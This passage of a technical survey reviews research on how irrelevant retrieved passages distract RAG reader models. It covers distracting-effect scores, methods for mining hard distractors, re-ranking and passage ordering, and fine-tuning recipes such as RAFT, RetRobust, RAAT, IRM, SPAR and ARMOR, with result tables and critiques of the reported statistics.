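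The experimenters screened distractors roughly, excluding a passage only if it contained the reference answer word for word. The answer to the Nigerian question is "Till September", but one of the BM25 passages treated as distractors describes a wet season that ends in September and south-west winds that bring heavy rain, which is close to being evidence.

### Measuring the distracting effect

Amiraz and colleagues replaced the division into hard and random distractors with a number. They show a model the question q and a single irrelevant passage p. The prompt tells it to answer from the passage alone and to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer is not there. The distracting effect is

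DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

If a model abstains with probability 0.95, the passage has a distracting effect of 0.05. Measuring this effect takes little compute because it requires only the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", without generating any text. Amiraz and colleagues call a passage hard if its distracting effect is above 0.8 and weak if it is below 0.2.

For example, one question asks when the Japanese animated series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The answer is April 2005. A retrieved passage about a later English version, which the channel showed from September 2007, scored 1.0 with all seven models in the study. Llama-3.2-3B gave the 2007 date even when the prompt also contained the gold passage.

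To check that the score predicts real errors, the researchers added one weak or one hard distractor to the gold passage for questions from Natural Questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent with the gold passage alone, then the points that each kind of distractor cost, averaged over both orders of the two passages:

| Reader | Gold only | Lost to a weak distractor | Lost to a hard distractor |
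|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

A single hard distractor lowers performance by 6 to 11 points across the seven readers, and the 70-billion-parameter model loses nearly as much as the 8-billion-parameter one. Passages that are more distracting for one model also tend to be more distracting for the others, so a distraction score from one reader is useful for another.

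The measure has weaknesses. A model may answer from memory although the prompt forbids it, which raises the score of every passage for that question. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score to rank passages for the same question, but they apply their cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.2 across questions. Falcon-3-3B often did not follow the instruction to abstain, so nearly every passage scored as distracting for that model. Amiraz and colleagues also acknowledge that a relevant passage can be labelled a distractor when a question has valid answers that the dataset does not list.

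### Finding harder distractors on purpose

An ordinary retriever does not always return a hard distractor, and a small collection may not contain one, so Amiraz and colleagues used two further methods to get them.

Answer-skewed retrieval looks for passages that are close to the question and far from its answer. It subtracts the answer's vector from the question's before searching:

skewed query = E(question) − λ E(answer),

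where E is the encoder and λ sets the strength. Take made-up vectors with two dimensions, the first for the topic and the second for the answer. The question is (0.9, 0.44), the answer (0, 1), a gold passage (0.8, 0.6) and a distractor (1, 0). Scored by the dot product, the gold passage beats the distractor by 0.98 to 0.90. With λ = 1 the query becomes (0.9, −0.56), and the distractor wins by 0.90 to 0.38. The setting matters in practice. At λ = 0.5 the search returned almost the same passages as an ordinary one, and at λ = 2 it drifted off the topic and the average distracting effect fell to 0.08.

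The other method has a strong model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write distractors of four kinds:

| Kind | What the passage contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Facts close to the question, without the answer | Robert Lincoln's date of birth, when the question is about his father |
| Hypothetical | A different answer that holds in some other situation | For the usual fifth-anniversary gift, a week's hunting trip that couples took in ancient Rome |
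| Negation | A wrong answer, presented as false | A statement that people wrongly believe students' earnings to be tax-free |
| Modal statement | A wrong answer, presented as uncertain | A suggestion that builders may have raised the pyramids with a sloping embankment wound around them |

Of the four, modal statements were the most distracting on average and related-topic passages the least. Hedging or denying a wrong answer does little to stop a model from giving it. One generated passage calls it a popular misconception that Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B still answered with that film, even though the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*, was in the passage just before.

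Real retrieved passages were still more distracting on average than any kind of generated passage. The top irrelevant passage after retrieval and re-ranking was the most distracting one more often than the passage from any other method, although for about 48% of questions another method produced a more distracting one.

### Why re-ranking still helps

Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking are more distracting than those further down. Adding a re-ranker raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages in the top five positions. Even so, re-ranking improved answers in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

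Part of the explanation is that the average excludes gold passages, so it can rise when a re-ranker removes weak distractors. Suppose the top five passages are one gold passage and four distractors with scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.35. If a re-ranker replaces the two weakest distractors with gold passages from further down the ranking, the average over the remaining two rises to 0.60, even though no distractors were added.

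Re-rankers also bring new hard distractors into the top results. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same institute, reports that re-ranking the first 25 passages from BM25 raised the share of questions with at least one hard distractor in the top five from 37% to 49%. Yet Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy with those five passages also rose, from 51.2% to 59.3%.

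The same experiments suggest why it is worth accepting more hard distractors to get more relevant passages. Qwen-2.5-7B answered about 80% of questions correctly with one relevant passage among weak distractors. Making one of the distractors hard lowered accuracy by six or seven points. With no passages, the model averaged 44.5% on the three datasets. A relevant passage therefore raises accuracy by roughly five times as much as a hard distractor lowers it. At those rates, hard distractors in another 12% of questions lower accuracy by less than one point, and a relevant passage in another 12% raises it by more than four.

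Re-ranking improves accuracy less when the first retriever is already good. With BGE, a dense retriever, re-ranking raised accuracy only from 68.0% to 68.5% with the passages in ranked order, while the share of questions with a hard distractor in the top five passages rose from 50% to 53%.

### Putting the best passages at both ends

If some distractors always get through, one cheap response is to put them where the reader pays least attention. Jin and colleagues' re-ordering rule assumes the pattern that Liu and colleagues found in 2023, in which readers use the start and end of the context best. With k passages ranked from 1 (best) to k, passage i goes to position

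- (i + 1)/2 if i is odd
- k + 1 − i/2 if i is even.

With six passages numbered from best to worst, the reader gets them in the order 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 2, followed by the question. The two best passages are at the ends and the two worst are in the middle.

The rule relies on relevant passages ranking above distractors, which they do on average. In e5's top 100 for Natural Questions, the mean rank was 31 for relevant passages and 53 for hard negatives. But Amiraz and colleagues found that the most distracting passages also rank near the top, so the rule gives them the best positions too.

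Jin and colleagues tested reordering the retrieved passages with two retrievers, two readers and two datasets. Reordering made almost no difference with few passages but consistently helped with many. The gain was sometimes small; for Gemma-2-9B with e5 on Natural Questions, all the scores in both orders lie between about 52% and 55%.

Cuconasu and colleagues compared five ways of ordering passages and found little difference in their results. The table gives accuracy with the top five passages from BGE and a re-ranker.

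| Reader | Best first | Best last | Random | Best in the reader's preferred positions | Distractors in its least distracting positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

None of these orders was significantly better than random, with one exception at ten passages, a two-point gain for Qwen-2.5-7B with BGE and no re-ranker. Position did matter in controlled tests, where Qwen's accuracy varied between 79.0% and 82.7% as a relevant passage moved among weak distractors. A hard distractor was also more distracting at either end than in the middle. In a real ranking, the two effects roughly cancel. These results do not contradict Jin and colleagues, who also saw negligible gains with few passages,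 and the follow-up did not test 40 or 200 passages.

The case for the rule may be weaker for newer models. McKinnon (2025) reports in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* that Gemini 2.5 Flash found all 26 facts hidden in a very long context, wherever they were, though looking up single facts is an easy test.

Where a position bias remains, it may favour only the start of the context. *Lost at the End* (2026) moved only the gold passage in questions that combine text and images. Performance was best when the passage came early, and in five of six model-dataset pairs it did not recover at the end, where the rule puts the second-best passage. Where the question appears can matter more than the order of the passages. In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), ten small open models with four distractors averaged 39.9 F1 when the gold passage came first and 24.7 when the question came first. Testing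 the rule on current models with 40 or more retrieved passages would show whether it is still worth using.

### Training the reader on what a retriever returns

Jin and colleagues also trained the reader, in their case to handle the retriever's mistakes. Unlike focused learning, their method still uses a retriever at test time.

In the simpler version, each training example contains an instruction, the top 40 passages from e5, the question and the correct answer. The loss covers only the answer, so the reader has to learn which passages to use without direct supervision. The 50,000 examples came in equal parts from Natural Questions, Wizard of Wikipedia (conversations), FEVER (claims to verify) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). The researchers trained Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini-1.0-Pro, then tested them on nine datasets not used in training.

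The trained readers did better than the ordinary chat versions on all nine tests when both were given the same passages. On most tests, they also beat readers trained and tested without passages. Neither comparison shows how much of the gain comes from resisting distractors, because the training also teaches readers to give the short answers that score well on these tests. A reader trained with only gold passages would be a better control.

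A closer comparison adds the 50,000 retrieval examples to general chat training. For Gemma-2-9B, this raised accuracy from 56.9% to 60.3% on Natural Questions and from 71.6% to 74.8% on TriviaQA, a trivia set outside the training mix. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored out of ten, fell from 5.9 to 5.6.

More training data helped, but it did not remove the decline. These are Gemma-2-9B's scores on Natural Questions by number of training examples:

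| Passages at test | 5,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| 20 | 59.1 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 62.9 |
| 30 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| 40 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |

Accuracy still drops by two to four points between 10 and 40 passages, about as much as it does for the untrained chat version. Jin and colleagues report flatter curves on the other datasets, but on this one the training mostly raises accuracy across all passage counts.

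#### With written reasoning

In the second version, the reader first writes a paragraph explaining which passages are relevant and why, then answers. Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote the example paragraphs for training and was given the correct answer. If no passage supported that answer, it was instructed to explain the answer from its own knowledge.

One test question was which English chemist discovered the most elements. The chat version of Gemma-2 answered William Hyde Wollaston, and the reader trained without reasoning answered William Ramsay. The reader trained with reasoning picked out a passage crediting Humphry Davy with nine elements and correctly answered Davy.

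The version with a reasoning step consistently did better than the one without it. The gain seems largest when a question combines several facts. On the charts for Gemma-2, the best score on 2WikiMultiHopQA is about 44% without reasoning and close to 60% with it, while the two scores on TriviaQA are only a few points apart. The comparison uses 1,000 sampled questions per dataset. It doesn't isolate the reasoning step, because the reader also learns from a stronger model's explanations and may write up to 256 tokens instead of 32. A chat model asked to reason before answering might get some of the same benefit with no training.

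#### Data, retriever and length

Three further tests with Gemma-2-9B varied the training set.

- **Data mix.** With 50,000 examples in every case, the mixture of four sources did better on HotpotQA than any single source.
- **Retriever.** Training on passages from both BM25 and e5 gave the best results with all four retrievers at test time, including two that the training had not used. A reader trained on BM25's passages adapted better to Contriever, and one trained on e5's adapted better to BGE. Retrievers evidently make characteristic kinds of mistake, and a reader learns to handle the ones in its training data.
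- **Length.** Training with 40 passages, the most that fit in this model's context, gave the best accuracy at every number of passages tested. It beat training with 10 or 20 and also training with a varying number.

Training took about two hours on eight processors, and re-ranking 200 passages for each of TriviaQA's 11,313 questions took over an hour and a half on the same hardware. Training therefore took about as much computation as re-ranking for 15,000 questions.

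### Training on mined distractors

Amiraz and colleagues asked whether harder distractors make better training data. (Other fine-tuning recipes vary the mix of gold and irrelevant passages, and their distracting-effect score could also guide a selector trained on the reader's behaviour.) They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages in random order. Only the source of the passages differed:

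- **Retrieved:** the retriever's top five.
- **Re-ranked:** the top five after re-ranking.
- **Hard:** for half of the questions, one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones from all the methods combined; for the other half, the five most distracting and nothing relevant.

The test sets were the remaining questions from Natural Questions and three datasets not used in training. Each test set drew its passages equally from the same three sources.

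| Test set | Reader | No training | Retrieved | Re-ranked | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3B | 37.9 | 40.7 | 39.7 | 42.8 |
| | 8B | 40.3 | 46.9 | 47.0 | 49.4 |
| PopQA | 3B | 35.9 | 40.1 | 39.1 | 43.2 |
| | 8B | 39.3 | 49.5 | 51.2 | 50.4 |
| TriviaQA | 3B | 67.8 | 67.6 | 64.7 | 74.5 |
| | 8B | 73.5 | 78.7 | 79.4 | 82.0 |
| WebQuestions | 3B | 41.9 | 42.1 | 41.3 | 49.7 |
| | 8B | 40.6 | 48.0 | 48.6 | 51.0 |

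The headline gain of "up to 7.5%" is in percentage points and comes from WebQuestions, where the smaller reader with hard training outscored the same model trained on retrieved passages. Hard training scored highest in seven of the eight rows.

The test conditions favour hard training, however. A third of the test cases contain distractors mined in the same way as those in the hard training set, and most of the advantage comes from these cases. On Natural Questions with ordinary retrieved passages, the 8B reader scored 54.9% after training on retrieved passages and 51.8% after hard training. With mined distractors, it scored 39.1% after training on retrieved passages and 47.6% after hard training. Its results on PopQA and TriviaQA follow a similar pattern. Hard training did help the 3B reader with ordinary passages on TriviaQA and WebQuestions. A developer using the 8B reader with a normal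 retriever would do better to train it on the passages that retriever returns.

Training on hard passages helps most when no passage contains the answer. In those cases, the 8B reader's accuracy on Natural Questions was 12.8% without training, 21.0% after training on retrieved passages, and 32.0% after training on hard ones. When a relevant passage was present, the reader scored 59.8% after training on hard passages, compared with 62.4% after training on retrieved ones. The reader has mostly learned to answer from memory when the context is useless.

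The cause may be how often training examples lack a relevant passage, rather than how difficult the distractors are. Half of the hard training examples have no relevant passage, and the reader still has to produce the right answer. The published averages imply that only about 21% of the test cases with retrieved passages lack one, and the share in the retrieved training set was probably similar. Training on ordinary passages, with no relevant passage in half of the examples, would show whether mining hard distractors adds anything.

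This kind of training mainly raises g, the term in the filtering break-even formula for accuracy when the filter has lost the gold passage. With the earlier invented values of 0.75 for the short context and 0.60 for the full one, raising g from 0.30 to 0.45 lowers the recall a filter needs from 0.67 to 0.50. Training on hard distractors can therefore make an imperfect filter more useful, but the reader then answers from memory in cases where a user might prefer it to abstain.

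## Fine-tuning with distractors, and whether stronger models still need it

Training on mined distractors is one of a family of methods, begun in 2023, that fine-tune the reader so that poor contexts do less harm. The methods differ in their training passages and loss functions. Researchers developed them on models such as Llama 2, which were easily misled by distracting text. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether the more elaborate methods still help stronger models.

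### RAFT: quoting the gold document

*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) is a method for fine-tuning readers that will answer questions about one fixed collection, such as a company's own files. In a chosen share of the training examples, the context holds the gold document and four distractors, while the rest have only distractors. The target output is an explanation that quotes the gold document word for word, followed by the answer. GPT-4 wrote these explanations from the question, the context and the correct answer.

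The example below adapts one from the paper. The question comes from HotpotQA and needs two gold passages, so the context has six in all. The last three distractors are made up.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | In which city is the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company? |
| Gold passage 1 | The Oberoi family is known for its hotels, which it runs through the Oberoi Group. |
| Gold passage 2 | The Oberoi Group has its head office in Delhi. |
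| Distractor 1 | A Ritz-Carlton hotel stands in the centre of Jakarta, next to a JW Marriott. |
| Distractor 2 | A rival Indian hotel chain has its head office in Mumbai. |
| Distractor 3 | Delhi has several large railway stations. |
| Distractor 4 | A family in Cairo owns three hotels on the Nile. |
| Target output | A quotation from passage 1 linking the family to the group, a quotation from passage 2 placing the group's head office, then "Delhi" |

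An example without gold passages keeps the four distractors and the same target, so the reader learns to quote from memory text that is missing from its context. Zhang and colleagues intend this, because their test questions concern the same documents as the training questions. If the reader is used on new documents, the same habit could lead it to invent quotations.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on questions and answers without documents. These are some of the scores, in per cent. The last column is for a test of whether the model can write correct calls to software on the Hugging Face platform.

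| Reader | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with documents | 58.8 | 0.03 | 26.4 |
| Trained on questions and answers, without documents | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 |
| Trained on questions and answers, with documents | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 |
| RAFT without written reasoning | 68.3 | 25.6 | 59.1 |
| RAFT | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-3.5, with documents | 71.6 | 41.5 | 29.1 |

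The reader trained without documents lost 18 points on the Hugging Face test when it received them, so training with documents clearly matters. The near-zero HotpotQA scores are too low for distraction to explain. Zhang and colleagues attribute the untrained model's poor results to an answering style that did not match the reference answers. On HotpotQA, RAFT scored 31 points higher than the other fine-tuned reader did with documents, and written reasoning accounts for about a third of that lead.

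A more direct test of distractors varied their number in training and gave every model three retrieved documents at test time. Models trained on the gold document alone generally did worse than those also trained on distractors. The best number of distractors was three for Natural Questions, two for TriviaQA and one for HotpotQA, all below the four in the standard recipe. The best share of training examples with a gold document also varied by dataset, from 40% to 100%.

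Later training methods keep the main elements of RAFT. *PrismRAG* (Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) also mixes gold evidence with subtle distractors and trains the reader to plan and reason before it answers.

### RetRobust, RAAT and IRM

RetRobust, the training method in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023), uses a mix of top-ranked, low-ranked and random passages. The reader model has to use a passage when it helps and answer from memory when it doesn't.

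Compared with training on top-ranked passages only, the mix raised average scores by 0.2 points when the test passages were top-ranked, 0.4 when they were low-ranked and 3.2 when they were random. The gain was therefore largest for the passages least like a real retriever's output. In one comparison on Natural Questions, fine-tuning helped more than model size when the context included the top search result. Llama-2-13B fine-tuned with RetRobust scored 45.7, while Llama-2-70B without fine-tuning scored at most 42.4. Without retrieval, the 70B model still beat a fine-tuned 13B model by 38.4 to 34.1.

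Two other recipes change the loss as well as the data. RAAT (retrieval-augmented adaptive adversarial training) gives the model each question with one gold context and three noisy ones. It then minimises

L_RAAT = L_max + w (L_max − L_min)²,

where L_max and L_min are the highest and lowest losses among the contexts and w is a weight. Suppose the four losses are 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2. Ordinary training on all four would minimise their average, 0.70. With w = 0.5, the RAAT loss is 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 1.52, and the two middle contexts have no influence on it.

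IRM (invariant risk minimisation) works with retrieval conditions, such as gold passages, top-ranked passages and noisy ones. If R_e is the average loss in condition e, training minimises

L_IRM = Σ_e R_e + β Var(R_1, …, R_m).

Losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 in three conditions sum to 2.1 and have a variance of 0.06, so adding the variance times β = 10 gives a total of 2.7. A reader with a loss of 0.7 in every condition has the same average loss but a total of 2.1. Both penalties also shrink if the reader gets worse in its easiest condition, so similar losses across conditions do not guarantee higher accuracy.

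### How much noise to train on

RAFT's experiments left open how many training examples should lack a gold passage. Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Assessing “Implicit” Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, using five open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters and five sets of questions. They replaced the gold context with a distracting one in 0%, 20% or 50% of the training examples. For each question, the distracting context was the document from a retriever's top ten that shared the fewest words with the answer.

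Training on gold contexts alone made readers somewhat worse on distracting ones, mainly on the easier datasets. Adding distracting examples to the training data reversed this. When they made up half of it, readers given a distracting context did about as well on three of the datasets as readers trained and tested with no context, which is the most one can expect when the context is useless. Accuracy on gold contexts did not fall, even though the readers had seen half as many of them in training. Distracting contexts still lowered accuracy somewhat on MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several passages, and on TopiOCQA, where each question continues a conversation.

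Each test context contained either the gold evidence or a distraction, so the experiment did not measure how well a reader finds a gold passage among distractors. As with training on mined distractors, g is the term in the break-even formula that improved.

Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost more accuracy to distracting contexts than the open models did, particularly on general-knowledge and science questions. A model that knows more answers can lose more accuracy, so a larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model is easier to distract. But the drop does show that a stronger model could still benefit from protection against distracting text.

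### Elaborate recipes on stronger models

Ding and colleagues compared the recipes on Natural Questions, WebQuestions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Every reader model received five retrieved passages at test time. The main comparison is between Llama-2-7B (2023) and Llama-3-8B (2024). The table gives exact-match scores averaged over the four datasets.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
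| None | 2.21 | 34.78 |
| Worst recipe | 35.62 | 41.36 |
| Gold passage only | 39.34 | 46.01 |
| Random retrieved passage | 41.07 | 48.30 |
| Best recipe | 46.72 | 49.15 |

The gap between the best and worst recipes falls from 11.1 points with Llama-2-7B to 7.8 with Llama-3-8B. The gap between the best recipe and a simple one, training on a random retrieved passage, shrinks more, from 5.7 points to 0.9.

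The 0.9-point difference is within sampling error. WebQuestions makes up a quarter of each average but has only 278 test questions. At scores near 50%, its standard error is 3.0 points, so the standard error of the four-dataset average is about 0.8 points.

The most striking figure in the paper comes from the same small dataset, WebQuestions. Ding and colleagues express each gap as a percentage of the worst score, and it falls from 59.6% for Llama-2-7B to 16.9% for the stronger model. Llama-2-7B's scores are 53.96 and 33.81, a difference of 20 points, or 56 questions. Some percentages in an earlier version of the paper did not match its scores, but this one does. Using percentages also exaggerates the contrast between the models, because the weaker model's gap is divided by a lower score.

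The scores for individual recipes show where the gaps come from. The Llama columns are for HotpotQA, and the Qwen columns are averages over all four datasets. RALM is a plain retrieval-augmented baseline that the paper counts as one of the recipes.

| Recipe | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RALM | 26.2 | 27.6 | 36.2 | 38.4 |
| RetRobust | 31.3 | 36.1 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
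| Top-ranked passage | 31.8 | 36.7 | 39.3 | 41.2 |
| Gold passage | 30.7 | 35.5 | 38.7 | 40.8 |
| Random retrieved passage | 30.9 | 36.0 | 39.4 | 40.7 |
| Irrelevant passage | 31.0 | 35.3 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
| IRM | 34.4 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 40.6 |

The gap on HotpotQA grows from 8.2 points for Llama-2-7B to 9.1 for Llama-3-8B when RALM is included, but shrinks from 3.7 to 1.5 when it is excluded. Much of the decrease comes from IRM, which was the best recipe for Llama-2-7B but no better than the simple ones for Llama-3-8B. IRM had no advantage on the older Qwen model either, so its success on Llama-2-7B may be specific to that model.

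#### Size or generation

A further comparison covers models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but only with RetRobust and the top-ranked, gold and random recipes. It doesn't test whether IRM or RAAT loses its value as models grow. These are the gaps between the best and worst of the four recipes, in points of exact match:

| Reader | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.4 | 3.1 |
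| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The gaps are all small and do not shrink steadily as models get larger. Llama-2-70B is more sensitive to the choice of recipe than Qwen2.5-3B, which has less than a twentieth of its parameters. The evidence that newer models need less elaborate training is therefore stronger than the evidence that larger models do.

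The contexts were short, with five Wikipedia passages totaling roughly 1,000 tokens, compared with about 8,000 in the 50-document test of focused learning. Recipes that do equally well with five passages could still differ with 50, where each reader has many more chances to make a mistake.

### Simpler training is not the same as no training

Ding and colleagues conclude that effort spent on complex training brings diminishing returns, and their data support this for the recipes they tested. The data do not show that a strong reader can do without training, since fine-tuning on random retrieved passages raised Llama-3-8B's score by 13.5 points, from 34.78 to 48.30.

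Only part of that gain comes from resisting distractors. Training on gold passages alone raised the score to 46.01. The random passages added another 2.3 points, compared with 1.7 for Llama-2-7B, so the benefit of noisy training data over clean data did not shrink between these two models. The benefit is less certain at the largest sizes. Among the three readers with 70 billion parameters or more, random passages did between 1.1 points worse and 1.2 points better than gold ones.

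Most of the rest is probably the reader learning what each dataset expects. Ding and colleagues also trained readers on HotpotQA and tested them on the other datasets. The table gives the points that training on random passages added to Llama-3-8B's exact match:

| Test set | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 13.3 | 4.1 |
| WebQuestions | 26.3 | 1.7 |
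| TriviaQA | 1.8 | 3.1 |

A general ability to ignore distractors should carry over from one dataset to another, but reference answers differ in length and wording between datasets, and exact match gives credit only when an answer matches both. The untrained Llama-2-7B is an extreme case. It matched none of the reference answers on WebQuestions but scored 13.1 F1, so some of its answers evidently contained the right words among others.

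Ding and colleagues suggest that stronger models need less help because their confidence is a better guide to whether they are right. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B's confidence on HotpotQA averaged 93.8% for correct answers and 95.8% for wrong ones, while Llama-3-8B's averaged 97.5% and 91.3%. The Llama 2 comparison is weak because only 3.3% of the model's answers counted as correct, and those counted as wrong probably included right answers written as full sentences. Fine-tuning on random passages also helped Llama-3-8B, widening the gap between its confidence in correct and wrong answers from 6.2 points to 12.8.

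A better test of whether training matters less for stronger models would compare trained and untrained readers on the gold passage, with and without distractors. Resistance could then be measured directly as the amount by which training reduces the performance drop from distractors. The test would also need current models, since the newest in Ding and colleagues' comparison date from 2024.

### Two approaches from 2026

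One recent method addresses distractors early, by adding a term to the pretraining objective before the model has seen any question-answering data. Another works late in training and teaches a small reader model separate skills for handling retrieved text.

#### Anti-interference pretraining

Ordinary pretraining rewards a model for using earlier text that helps predict the next token, but never directly rewards it for ignoring text that doesn't. *Learning When Not to Listen* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2026) adds such a reward with a method called SPAR. The model processes a training text twice, once as written and once with the chunks of its distant opening part shuffled and the later part unchanged.

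For some tokens in the later part, the distant text is real evidence, and the model should not learn to ignore it. A gate therefore selects a token x_t only if it meets two conditions:

p_short(x_t) ≥ τ_abs and log p_full(x_t) − log p_short(x_t) ≤ τ_gap.

Here p_short is the probability the model gives the correct token from the most recent text alone, p_full is the probability it gives from the whole text, and the two τ values are thresholds. If a token's probability is 0.90 from the recent text and 0.92 from the whole text, the difference in logs is 0.02. The distant text adds almost nothing, so the gate would normally select the token. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.80, the token depends on the distant text and the gate does not select it.

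SPAR adds a loss on the selected tokens that penalises any difference between the model's predictions for the original and shuffled versions. Focused learning also trains on two versions of a text, but it makes their overall representations more similar, whereas SPAR constrains only the predictions that should not depend on the distant text.

Zhu and colleagues continued pretraining several existing models with and without SPAR, using equal computation, then tested them on RULER, a set of 13 artificial long-context tasks. The last two columns show the gain when they applied the extra loss to randomly chosen tokens or to every token in the later part.

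| Model | Ordinary training | SPAR | Gain | Random tokens | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57.8 | 60.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.1 | 79.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64.2 | 67.5 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.4 | 80.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Applying the penalty to every token removes most of the benefit, presumably because it also discourages the model from using distant evidence. On HELMET, whose tasks include questions over retrieved passages, these four models gained between 0.5 and 1.6 points. All but Qwen2.5-3B gained less on HELMET than on RULER. In a separate experiment, a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch improved from 9.4 to 13.0 on NoLiMa, the test without shared keywords.

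Within each family, the larger model gained less, which fits diminishing returns. Shuffled text also disturbs a model less than a hard distractor does. Zhu and colleagues did not fine-tune the resulting models on distractors, so it is unclear whether the gains from the two kinds of training would add up.

#### A curriculum of separate skills

*ARMOR* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) divides resistance to noise into three skills: knowing when to search, judging which retrieved documents are useful, and answering from a noisy context. It trains the reader first on worked examples, then with rewards. In each round of reward training, a scheduler picks one skill to practise, favouring those whose rewards have changed most from their earlier best.

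The training questions came from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, so HotpotQA is an out-of-domain test. The table shows Qwen-3-1.7B's scores, with GPT-5 judging whether each answer was correct. IRCoT alternates between reasoning and searching, and Chain-of-Note writes a note on each document before answering.

| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 47.6 | 24.0 | 45.1 |
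| IRCoT | 50.6 | 32.0 | 55.4 |
| Chain-of-Note | 63.6 | 29.3 | 54.5 |
| ARMOR, worked examples only | 70.4 | 38.7 | 47.5 |
| ARMOR, full training | 79.1 | 54.7 | 57.7 |

ARMOR's average is 14.7 points above Chain-of-Note's, but most of that lead comes from the two in-domain sets. On HotpotQA, it beats IRCoT by only 2.3 points, about one standard error with 500 questions. Llama-3.2-3B did better out-of-domain, with 66.9 for ARMOR and 60.1 for IRCoT. (The exact-match figures are less reliable. For Qwen on HotpotQA, the paper prints an exact match of 58.0 and an F1 of 54.9, which is impossible under the usual definitions, since every exact match has an F1 of 100%.)

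Training details can still matter a great deal for a small model, and the order of practice had a large effect here. Qwen-3-1.7B averaged 63.9 with the scheduler, 48.1 with skills chosen at random and 33.5 with a fixed sequence. Ordinary reward training on final answers reached 52.1, about the same as the worked examples alone.

Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of distractors in a test with five documents. With one useful document and four distractors, the same proportions as in RAFT, ARMOR still answered 69% of questions correctly. The largest reader they trained has four billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether a curriculum like this would help a stronger one.

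## Reinforcement learning against retrieval, inside and outside the training domain

ARMOR used rewards to train small readers on short contexts. *Exploring Fine-Tuning for In-Context Retrieval and Efficient KV-Caching* (Molfese, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) used rewards to train readers on contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, then compared them with retrieval on books and financial reports of up to a million tokens. Like Wu and colleagues' experiment on Mistral 7B, it compares training with filtering on a single model, but it also tests both on texts unlike the training data. The model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, an open model with seven billion parameters that accepts a million tokens.

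### Learning from scored attempts

The training questions come from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. For each question, a strong dense retriever supplied Wikipedia passages of about 100 words, which the researchers shuffled together with the gold passages and numbered. One question is whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first. Two of its passages describe those magazines, and the rest are about other magazines and their publishers.

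A strong retriever also finds useful passages that the datasets do not label as gold. Molfese and colleagues searched for these by text matching, had a language model check the matches, and labelled the ones that passed as gold. This raised the average number of gold passages per question from two to about four.

Supervised fine-tuning relies on reference answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores. The method here is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

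1. The model answers the same question several times (five in this experiment).
2. A reward function gives each answer i a score r_i.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others.

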